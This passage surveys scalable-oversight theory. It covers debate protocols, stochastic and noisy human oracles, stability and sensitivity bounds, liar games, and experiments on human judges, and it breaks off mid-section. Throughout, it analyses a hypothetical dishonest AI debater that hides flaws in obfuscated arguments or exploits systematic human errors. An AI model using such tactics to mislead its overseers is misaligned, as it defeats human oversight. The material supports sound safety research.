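In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider arguments that the debaters can work through in full. They model a written procedure as a machine M and human judgement as an oracle. They require that the honest debater can win with little more work than M takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

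Suppose that M takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, and that the person always gives the same answer to the same question. There is then a debate that the honest debater always wins, in which

- the honest debater works for O(T log T) steps,
- the judge works for O(S log T) steps, and
- the judge puts O(1) queries to the person, which means a fixed number that does not grow with T.

The debate uses the halving method from the PSPACE proof. Suppose the procedure is to go through 10,000 hotel bills and refuse the report if more than five are extravagant. The clerk would judge seven to be extravagant, but Alice claims only four are. The machine has to store only the current line and the count so far.

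Bob has carried out the procedure himself, predicting the clerk's verdict on each bill, so he can compare Alice's counts with his own and she can't hide the flaw. At most 14 rounds of halving narrow their disagreement to one line. Alice says the count stayed at 1 at line 3,127, and Bob says it rose to 2. The judge asks the clerk whether the bill on that line is extravagant.

Alice runs the procedure once, and Bob's checks take a number of steps proportional to T. The judge reads roughly log T descriptions of the machine's memory, each of size S, and asks the clerk one question. If the machine uses a lot of memory, cross-examination can replace S with the length of a single query.

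The clerk answers only one question, but each debater has predicted up to 10,000 of the clerk's verdicts. The theorem lets the debaters query the oracle freely, because an AI system may already know a lot about human judgement from its training. Only the judge's queries count as human work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this may overestimate the accuracy of AI systems, and they leave open whether the debaters could manage with an approximately correct oracle.

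The protocol also works when Alice has to find a solution as well as defend it. She writes down her proposed solution, and the two then debate the procedure for checking it. The limit on her work doesn't include finding the proposed solution.

### When the same question gets different answers

Suppose the procedure is a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Experts will disagree about some studies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore also covers a stochastic oracle, which answers each question yes or no at random. The probability of a yes is fixed for each question, and each answer is a fresh draw, so M's output is random too. Alice claims that M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and if she is wrong, the probability is below 1/3.

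However, tiny errors can add up. Suppose a program passes a report only if the clerk says yes to all 10,000 lines, and this clerk always says yes. If Alice puts the chance of each yes at 99.99%, she is almost exactly right about every line. But her estimates imply that the chance of 10,000 yeses in a row is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, when it is really 100%.

The theorem therefore limits how much M can magnify such errors. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

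|Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K × max_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|,

where M^O is M with the oracle O, and z ranges over all possible questions. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, M's output probability changes by at most K points. A program that asks about one line at random and returns the answer has K = 1. The program that needs 10,000 yeses has K = 10,000. A majority vote over 10,000 answers that are each close to a coin flip has a K of almost 80.

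The debate goes through M's steps in order.

1. Alice states the probability that the person would answer yes, say 0.75.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, say 0.62 and 0.81. They add the two and drop the whole number, which leaves 0.43. Because 0.43 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if the person had said yes. If either debater chooses honestly at random, the result is random, so neither can rig it alone.
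3. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then collects r answers to that one question. Alice wins if the share of yeses is within 1/(4d) of her figure, and Bob wins otherwise.
4. If Bob never stops the debate, the output of the last step is the verdict.

The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 d² log 100. The verdict is right with probability at least 3/5, and the judge can raise this probability by holding several debates and taking the majority verdict. The number of answers depends only on K, not on the procedure's length T.

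However, the constant is very large. For K = 1, d is 150 and Alice's figure has to be within 1/600 of the observed share. The proof uses natural logarithms, so r is about 20 million answers to a single question. For a 10,000-line report, carrying out the procedure itself would be far easier, as it takes 10,000 answers and gives the right result at least two times in three. For the majority vote with K = 80, r is about 127 billion.

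These constants are larger than they need to be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same confidence with one sixth as many answers, or about 3.3 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof with different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. But even with better constants, the number of answers still depends on K², so the method saves human work only if K grows more slowly than √T.

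### When the full record is too long

A calculation may be easy for an AI system but very long when written out in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers quickly by using patterns from its training data. To justify one of these patterns to a person, the model might have to go through as much material as is in the training data.

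Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 10,000 steps that other AI systems can judge but people can't, and justifying each step to a person takes 10,000 more. Justifying them all would take 100 million steps. Alice could instead write out her own 10,000 steps, let Bob pick a doubtful one, and justify only that one, for a total of 20,000 steps.

But this recursive debate brings back the hidden flaw. Alice's steps may include claims that neither debater can check quickly, such as "there is no factor of RSA-2048 in this range". Bob may again need to work through the justification of every step to be sure of finding the false claim.

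The 2024 post explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. He multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy gives a false answer, Bob can prove that it's false. A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if the two questions were similarly difficult, and that the researchers didn't know how to state such a condition usefully. For some puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, Bob can't create such a test, because producing a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

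### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is more likely the closer Bob's estimate is to her answer.
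2. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also determines the probability of each subclaim on its own.
3. Alice may say that Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was too low or too high. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's new probabilities, and works out whether the claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", her reward is this outcome minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", it is the reverse. A negative reward is a loss.
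4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. In the last round, the outcome comes from the person's judgement.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which, so he gives each claim of "no factor here" a 99% chance of being true. Suppose Alice then says that 99% is too low for one of these claims, and the truth about that range is revealed. She has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99. Her average gain is zero, and she can do better only if she has some idea where the factor is.

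A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on 100 facts, all of them true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each fact, so Alice can gain no more than 0.01 by challenging him on any one of them.

The trick works much less well if the claim depends on a majority. Suppose the claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and 66 of them support it. It is false only if at least 17 of the 66 are unsound, leaving no more than 49, which is not a majority. If Bob insists that the claim is false, he must give those 66 papers an average probability of at least 17/66 (about 26%) of being unsound. Alice can gain much more by challenging him on a paper he doubts.

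Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall result is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are related. The 100 necessary facts give ρ = 100, whereas the papers give ρ = 66/17 (about 3.9). The first version, from 2025, defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

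Each round's stakes are ρ times the previous round's, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in a mistake gains more than she has lost. For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is as small as we like, though a smaller η makes more work for Bob.

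Alice therefore earns more on average by answering correctly. Stability is necessary only for the first part. If Alice has a true claim but no stable argument for it, she may lose. She still can't gain by lying with an unstable argument.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular one. The theorem is also demanding. For Alice to answer more than 90% of questions correctly with ρ = 4 and three levels, it requires her arguments to be stable on all but one question in 12,800, and she must be able to answer all the subclaims equally often.

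The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses the best reply to it. A Bob who does well against one version of Alice may do badly against another, so training has to let him adapt to her.

To prove that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who gives every combination of answers the same probability. They adjust his probabilities whenever Alice's strategy could detect a difference between them and the truth, and they show that a limited number of adjustments is enough. Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth, so training has to find such a Bob some other way.

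Bob's work is also proportional to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, because he has to consider every combination of answers. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 2.5 × 10^89 for the 99 papers, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that split each claim into a few parts.

### Fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of stable argument in a simpler protocol that avoids these limitations. The protocol relies on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong answers from Alice can change the overall result. This sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable.

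Let f be the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims, and let z be the list of answers Alice gives. A sensitive block is a set B of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers changes the result of f. For example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a sensitive block. We give every sensitive block a weight w_B of zero or more and make the total as large as possible, on the condition that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1:

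fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_(B∋i) w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, meaning that both the total and the conditions are sums of the unknown weights. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here, the dual puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

fbs_z(f) = min Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_(i∈B) t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B, with every t_i at least zero.

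We can set t_i = 1/17 for each of the 66 supporting papers and 0 for the other 33. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting papers, so its weight is at least 1. The total is 66/17, so the fractional block sensitivity is at most 66/17. To show that it is no smaller, we divide a total weight of 66/17 equally among all the sets of 17 supporting papers. Each supporting paper belongs to 17/66 of these sets, so the sets containing it have a total weight of exactly 1. Both programs therefore give 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give 4 because they treat the votes as fractions and ignore the rounding.

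| Rule for 99 papers | Alice's answers | Errors needed to change the result | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must support the claim | 66 support it | 17 | about 3.9 |
| A majority must support the claim | 50 support it | 1 | 50 |
| All must support the claim (AND) | all 99 support it | 1 | 99 |
| All must support the claim (AND) | one does not | 1 | 1 |

With 50 supporters, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1 in the dual. Under the AND rule, the same is true of all 99 papers if Alice says they all pass. But if she says that one paper fails, the result can change only if that answer is wrong, so Bob knows which answer to check. The sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule.

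### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

The debaters first agree on a limit ρ for the sensitivity. At each level of the debate, they do the following.

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each of them. She loses at once if her answers don't lead to the result she has claimed.
2. Bob solves the dual program. If the fractional block sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
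3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. The debate continues with Alice's answer to that subclaim.

After d levels, the judge asks the person about the one remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The proof follows the false answer down through the levels.

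1. Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly.
2. Correcting the answers in B would give the true result, which differs from hers. B is therefore a sensitive block, and the weights t_i in B add up to at least 1.
3. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim in B with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
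4. If he does, Alice is defending a false answer at the next level too. The probability that this happens at all d levels, unless she fails a check first, is at least 1/ρ^d.
5. The person then contradicts her final answer, and she loses.

Suppose the claim about 99 papers has three levels. The soundness of each paper depends on a majority of 99 further claims, and each of those depends on 99 more, so there are 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. With ρ = 4, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64 in each debate. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a lying Alice. With 293 debates, the chance of catching a lie is above 99%, and the person answers at most 293 questions.

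Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, and playing honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. However, Bob must solve the dual program, which has a condition for every sensitive block. For the 66 supporting papers, that means more than 10^29 conditions, and the calculation is easy only because the majority rule is symmetric. A less regular rule with as many subclaims could make it too hard for him.

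The protocol doesn't make it any easier to check arguments in which every step matters. Suppose Alice gives a proof of 1,024 steps and repeatedly splits it in half. Each split is an AND of two claims, with a sensitivity of only 2, so she passes the check. But there are ten levels, so the protocol guarantees only a 1 in 1,024 (2^10) chance of catching a single false step, the same as picking a step at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead give mathematical proofs in a computer-checkable form, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Single-prover proofs for robust computations rely on the same distinction, since an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/ε.

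### Why fewer questions are not enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if the person is a black box. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees every subclaim and can talk to Alice for as long as they like. Suppose the fractional block sensitivity at every split is at least ρ when all the answers are correct. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for ε below 1/2, the checker must ask at least

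(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. If every vote in the three-level example is 66 to 33, a checker who is right 99% of the time needs at least 58.

The proof shows that a checker who asks fewer questions can miss a change that reverses the result.

1. For each question at the bottom, note the probability that the checker asks it. If the checker asks at most m questions, these probabilities add up to at most m.
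2. Consider the rule that combines all the bottom answers into the final result. Its fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ^d. If we draw one of its sensitive blocks at random, in proportion to the optimal weights w_B, any given question is in that block with a probability of at most 1/ρ^d.
3. There must therefore be a sensitive block that the checker asks about with a probability of at most m/ρ^d.
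4. Replace the person with one who gives the opposite answer to every question in that block. The final result is now different, but the checker can't notice unless they ask one of those questions. With ten questions in the three-level example, the chance of this is at most 17%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem for doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks only one question. In that method, Bob has already predicted the person's answer to every question, and the lower bound counts his predictions as queries. In the three-level example, the method would need only one human answer, but the two debaters would have to work through all 970,299 questions. With ten levels there would be about 10^20 questions, and the protocol from Li and colleagues would need a few million debates.

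The lower bound also assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. If all 99 papers depend on the same experiment and every question asks whether that experiment was sound, one answer is enough. Different questions can also have related answers, but step 4 of the proof allows the new person to disagree with the original about any set of questions, even if they agree on very similar ones. A checker who knows that a clerk treats similar hotel bills alike may therefore need fewer questions.

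## What if the person's answers are sometimes wrong?

A program can often correct for a person's mistakes, but the extra work this takes depends on how the mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are. Repeating a question helps when the errors are independent, but if the person consistently gets it wrong, the program has to find a different question that bears on the same fact, and there may not be one.

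### Independent errors

Suppose the clerk judges a line correctly with probability 2/3, independently each time the program asks. The program asks about the line r times, where r is odd, and takes the majority answer.

1. The majority is wrong only if more than half of the r answers are wrong.
2. A particular series of answers with k wrong ones has probability (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(r−k). If k is more than half of r, this is less than (1/3)^(r/2) × (2/3)^(r/2) = (2/9)^(r/2).
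3. There are 2^r possible series, so the majority is wrong with probability less than 2^r × (2/9)^(r/2) = (8/9)^(r/2).
4. To bring this down to δ, the program needs r = 2 ln(1/δ) / ln(9/8), or about 17 ln(1/δ).

Asking three times reduces the chance of error only from 33% to 26%. By this formula, 79 answers are enough to reduce it to 1%, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 39 more. If the clerk errs with some other probability p below one half, we replace 9/8 with 1/(4p(1 − p)), as in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees*. For a clerk who is right only 51% of the time, the formula gives about 23,000 answers to reach 1%.

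To be 99% sure of all 10,000 lines, the program can allow an error probability of one in a million for each. That takes 235 answers per line, or 2.35 million in total. In general, this method turns d queries into about d log(d/Q), where Q is the accepted chance of a wrong result.

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) showed that only some problems need the extra factor of log d. The table gives its results, up to constant factors. In the second row, m is the smaller of K and N − K + 1.

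| Question about N lines | Queries if every answer is right | Queries with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the lines proper? | N | N log(1/Q) |
| Are at least K lines improper? | N | N log(m/Q) |
| Is the number of improper lines odd? | N | N log(N/Q) |
| Where does the running total first go wrong? | log N | log(N/Q) |

The first question takes few queries to answer because the program doesn't have to be equally sure of every line. It can keep a score for the current line, adding 1 for each "pass" and subtracting 1 for each "refuse". The program moves on to the next line if the score reaches +7 and refuses the report if the score falls to −20.

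- On a proper line, the score rises by an average of 1/3 per answer, so it takes about 21 answers to reach +7.
- An improper line reaches +7 with a probability of at most 1/2^7, which is less than 1%.
- A proper line falls to −20 with a probability of at most 1/2^20, so the chance that this happens on any of 10,000 proper lines is also below 1%.

The program therefore needs about 210,000 queries instead of 2.35 million. For ten million lines, the lower limit would have to be −30, but a proper line would still take about 21 answers. This shortcut doesn't work for the third question in the table, because a mistake about any single line reverses the result.

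Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, found the exact constant for the first two rows. When Q is small, the program needs about

N ln(m/Q) / ((1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p))

queries on average, and no method can do noticeably better. With p = 1/3 and Q = 1%, this is about 199,000 queries to find out whether all 10,000 lines are proper, so the scoring method is close to the best possible. Finding out whether at least 500 lines are improper takes about 468,000.

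*A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) proves that computing any yes-or-no function takes at least a constant times I log I queries. I is the total influence, the average number of lines in a random report that would each change the result if reversed. For the odd-or-even question, I is N. For the question of whether all lines are proper, I is almost zero, because a random report has so many improper lines that reversing one almost never changes the result. The bound is not useful in that case, because the program still needs about N queries.

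The upper bounds of Feige and colleagues still hold if the clerk's error rate varies, as long as each answer is right with at least the stated probability, independently of the others.

### A limited number of lies

In his 1976 autobiography, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a game in which one player thinks of a number from 1 to a million and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions are enough, because a million is just under 2^20. Ulam asked how many it would take if the first player could lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi had asked a similar question, so mathematicians call the version with lies the Rényi-Ulam game.

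The person may lie at most once, but the lie can come at the worst possible moment. The questioner could ask every question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, which takes at most 41 questions. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that the best strategy takes 25. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

Twenty-four questions are too few because they don't allow enough different series of answers. For each number, the player may tell no lie or may lie on any one of the 24 questions, which gives 25 different series. If two numbers could produce the same series, the questioner couldn't tell them apart. A million numbers therefore require 25 million series, but 24 yes-or-no answers allow only 2^24, or about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, a million numbers require 26 million series, and about 33.6 million are possible.

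The strategy with 25 questions begins by asking for the 20 binary digits of the number. One candidate, C, then fits all the answers, and 20 others each fit all but one, since any one of the answers could be the lie.

1. The questioner asks whether the number is C or one of 11 of the others. If the answer is no, either this is the lie and the number is C, or the number is one of the remaining nine. Ordinary halving finds it among these ten with four more questions.
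2. If the answer is yes, C and the 11 others remain. The questioner asks whether the number is C or one of four of them. A "no" leaves eight candidates for three questions.
3. After another yes, C and four others remain, and the questioner asks about C and one of the four. A "no" leaves four candidates for two questions.
4. After a third yes, C and one other remain. The questioner asks whether the number is C. A "yes" settles it, because the other candidate would now require two lies. After a "no", one last question decides between them.

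A lie adds only five questions because the questioner in effect also has to find out which of the 25 answers, if any, was false. That makes 26 possibilities, and telling them apart takes just under five yes-or-no answers. The same count shows that two lies require at least 29 questions in total. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) reports that mathematicians have also found nearly optimal strategies for games in which the number of lies grows in proportion to the number of questions.

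However, a guarantee of at most one lie is a strong assumption. A clerk who errs one time in three would give about eight wrong answers to 25 questions, so a strategy designed for one lie would probably fail.

### The same wrong answer every time

A clerk who misunderstands a rule will misapply it however often the program asks. Asking other clerks may not help either. In *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, Mazumdar and Saha (2017) report that majority voting sometimes increased the number of errors on several sets of answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. If 60% of people get a question wrong, the majority of 29 people will get it wrong more than 80% of the time.

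Mazumdar and Saha study "same cluster?" queries for n items in k clusters. The answer for each pair is wrong with probability p, and repeating a query always gives the same answer. *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle* (2021) calls this persistent noise.

The program can't repeat a question, but it can compare a new receipt with many receipts from the same cluster. All these comparisons have the same true answer, and their errors are independent. If p is 1/3, comparing the receipt with 79 members of a cluster and taking the majority answer gives an error probability below 1%, as 79 repetitions did.

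This requires large clusters. Suppose the program has sorted all but three receipts, and knows that the second belongs with either the first or the third, and that the remaining one belongs by itself. The only useful questions are whether the second belongs with the first and whether it belongs with the third. Both answers are right with probability (1 − p)² and both are wrong with probability p². Otherwise they contradict each other, and the program has to guess and is wrong half the time. Its chance of failure is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p. *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* (2016) likewise finds that the program fails with probability at least p, however many questions it asks.

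Even when all the clusters are of similar size, the program needs at least on the order of nk/(1 − 2p)² questions. The proof supposes that only one receipt remains to be sorted. If too few questions involve this receipt, most of the k clusters come up in hardly any of those questions. For at least four-fifths of the clusters, a receipt that belongs there is then put in the wrong cluster with probability at least 1/4. The program therefore needs on the order of k/(1 − 2p)² questions for nearly every receipt.

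Mazumdar and Saha give a method that uses at most log n times as many queries as this lower bound, up to a constant. For 10,000 receipts, ten clusters and p = 1/3, the lower bound is about 900,000 queries and the upper bound about 8.3 million, compared with about 50 million pairs in total, if we ignore constants and use natural logarithms. However, this method may take far too long to run. Their fast method uses on the order of nk² log n/(1 − 2p)⁴ queries, or about 750 million here. This is more than the number of pairs, so the fast method's guarantee is useful only for much larger collections.

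### Repairing errors with algebra

These clustering results all assume that an error about one pair doesn't make an error about another more likely. But a clerk who doesn't know what hotels cost in Lisbon may misjudge every bill from there. It is more cautious to assume only that the clerk is wrong about at most a small share ε of all questions, and that these could be any questions.

For some functions, this is enough to recover every answer. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced the method, called self-correction, in 1990. Suppose a calculator multiplies a whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and gives the remainder after division by 101. It is always wrong about 30 and right about everything else. The correct function f satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) if we also reduce the sums to remainders, so a program can find f(30) without asking the calculator for it.

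1. It picks a random number, say 12, and the calculator gives f(12) = 84.
2. It asks about the difference, 30 − 12 = 18, and the calculator gives f(18) = 25.
3. It adds the two answers. The sum is 109, which leaves a remainder of 8. This is correct, since 7 × 30 = 210 = 2 × 101 + 8.

Each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the chance of a wrong answer to it is at most ε. The sum of the two answers is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1%, taking the majority result of five such attempts gives a wrong result less than once in 10,000 times. A similar method works for low-degree polynomials.

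Nobody knows an equation like this for human judgement. Self-correction needs questions that are individually unrelated to the original but together determine its answer. The clerk may approve hotel bills of €110 and €190 but refuse one for their sum, €300, so the first two answers don't determine the third. Asking about similar bills is unlikely to help either, because a clerk who misjudges one bill from Lisbon will probably misjudge the next.

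### Letting a debater rewrite the answers

A program that can't repair the wrong answers may still be able to reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a debate protocol for this purpose. It assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, which gives the probability of each question, but nobody has to know which answers are wrong.

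The protocol is an ordinary debate about Alice's claim with one added rule. Bob may mark a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε, and replace the person's answers to them with any answers he likes.

Suppose Alice claims that at most 500 lines of a 10,000-line report are improper. The clerk is wrong about at most 1% of the lines, and μ gives every line the same probability. If the clerk would refuse 350 lines, Bob can raise the count to 450 by rewriting 100 verdicts, but Alice still wins. Her claim must be true, because the correct verdicts are among the rewritings Bob could have chosen. If the clerk would refuse 450 lines, Bob can raise the count to 550 and win, even if the clerk has made no mistakes.

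If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds when the answers to any share ε of the questions are wrong. This requirement rules out arguments in which a few answers decide the outcome, as do the Lipschitz and sensitivity conditions for debaters with limited power. Irving leaves open what happens if Bob can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

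A list of marked questions could be too long to write down, so Irving borrows cross-examination. A copy of Bob from the start of the debate, called Cliff, decides whether to mark each question as it comes up. The protocol also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff has to work out a good choice of questions before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to let him make the choice gradually.

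### Which questions count towards the share?

Irving hasn't settled which distribution to use for μ. One candidate is the distribution of questions that people normally answer. Another is the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask people, which researchers can observe by running the debates.

Ordinary bills may be very different from the bills that come up in debates. Suppose the clerk is wrong about 1% of ordinary hotel bills, and all of those are from Lisbon. Debaters who are trained to win may learn to argue mostly about Lisbon. If μ describes ordinary bills, the clerk meets the guarantee, but Bob can mark every bill from Lisbon, and no argument about them can succeed. If μ describes the bills that come up in debates, Bob can mark only a few of them, but the clerk may be wrong about most of them and so fail to meet the guarantee.

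Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One concerns the choice of ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the person's.

The other problem is that few questions may have an argument that still works after Bob rewrites answers. Dai replaces the person with an oracle for the halting problem and supposes that Alice and Bob disagree about whether a particular machine T halts. If μ gives every machine the same probability, the machines relevant to T are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can rewrite the answers about all of them. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure whether Bob may choose which answers to rewrite after seeing what the debate is about, but in Irving's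 protocol he may, because the copy of Bob comes after the question.

Irving replied only to the objection about ε, with two suggestions. Researchers could sometimes get more accurate answers from teams of experts with more time, and use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong, though this also requires knowing μ. They could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on the intended task, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing". It shows how many errors are tolerable for the task, but not whether people make fewer.

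Dai's halting example is weaker if μ describes the questions in the debate, because questions about machines related to T then make up a large share of the total, and Bob can't rewrite the answers to all of them. But that choice of μ makes it harder to show that the person meets the guarantee.

### An oracle that may always lie

A program can use a person's answers without any guarantee that they are correct if it checks everything it relies on. According to Cintioli's *Relativized Helping Operators* (2005), Uwe Schöning had a human operator in mind when he introduced robust oracle machines in 1985. The operator's knowledge or intuition should speed up the machine, but a bad operator should never make it give a wrong result.

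An oracle machine is robust if, on each input, it halts with the same output whatever oracle it has. An oracle helps the machine if the machine runs in polynomial time on every input when it uses that oracle. In 1987 Ker-I Ko introduced one-sided help, where the machine has to run in polynomial time only on inputs whose correct answer is yes.

Subset Sum allows one-sided help. Suppose a machine has to decide whether any selection from 60 receipts adds up to €3,120. It goes through the receipts and asks a clerk whether each one belongs in such a selection, given the choices so far. It then adds up the chosen receipts and answers yes if the total is right. Otherwise, it tries all 2^60 selections itself. If a selection exists, correct answers from the clerk spare the machine this search. Wrong answers can slow it down but can't make its result wrong. If no selection exists, the machine has to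 try all 2^60 even when the clerk makes no mistakes.

Ko proved that one-sided help is possible for exactly the problems in NP. The method for Subset Sum works for any problem in NP, since the machine can check the proof that the oracle gives it. Conversely, suppose some oracle gives one-sided help with a problem. If the correct answer to an input is yes, the oracle's answers during the fast run are a short proof of it. Anyone can check this proof by running the machine with those answers and seeing it accept, because a robust machine never accepts an input whose correct answer is no, whatever the oracle answers.

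By Schöning's theorem, full help is possible for exactly the problems in NP ∩ coNP, because it requires short proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have proofs checkable in polynomial time. One problem in NP ∩ coNP is whether a 617-digit number has a factor below a given limit. A helpful operator supplies all the prime factors, and the machine checks that each is prime and that their product is the original number. The complete list then shows whether any factor is below the limit.

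Letting the machine toss coins makes it more powerful. In *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, Arvind, Kobler and Schuler describe a version in which the right oracle makes the machine accept a true claim with probability at least 3/4, while no oracle makes it accept a false claim with probability 1/4 or more. If the machine runs in polynomial time, it can verify claims for every problem in NEXP, the same class that a judge can verify by questioning several provers separately. The oracle must be a fixed function, so the person may lie about anything but can't adapt the lies to earlier questions. A person who remembers those questions and adapts is like a single prover, with whom a judge can verify claims only for problems in PSPACE.

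Schöning's machines can use a person only to reduce the computation they do. Their output must be the same whatever the person says, so it can't depend on whether the clerk finds a hotel bill extravagant.

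## How well do real people meet the assumed guarantees?

Most of the theorems need a person who can follow instructions, answer small questions correctly or pick the right winner of a debate. Researchers have tested people on all three, mostly in small experiments, and found far more mistakes than the proofs allow.

### Continuing from someone else's notes

In HCH, each copy reads a short note, does a little work and passes on a new note. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe a test of a similar process in autumn 2018. They asked 103 volunteer programmers to work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, such as finding how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before a new player, who had seen none of the work, took over.

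The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and the relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each. The time varied widely between puzzles, since 15 of them had chains of five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay.

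One player recalled needing the whole ten minutes to read a ten-page document. The same player made good progress on a puzzle about primes because the notes called for a fast primality test, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because one wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end.

The relay was harder than the task in the HCH proofs, where each copy receives a rule and applies it once, because relay players also had to work out how to divide the puzzle. Their failures are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to write good instructions than of how well people follow them. The wrong line of code is a problem for the proofs too, because a chain of copies passes on an early mistake in the same way.

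### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to be valid. A claim counted as true only if the judges accepted every step.

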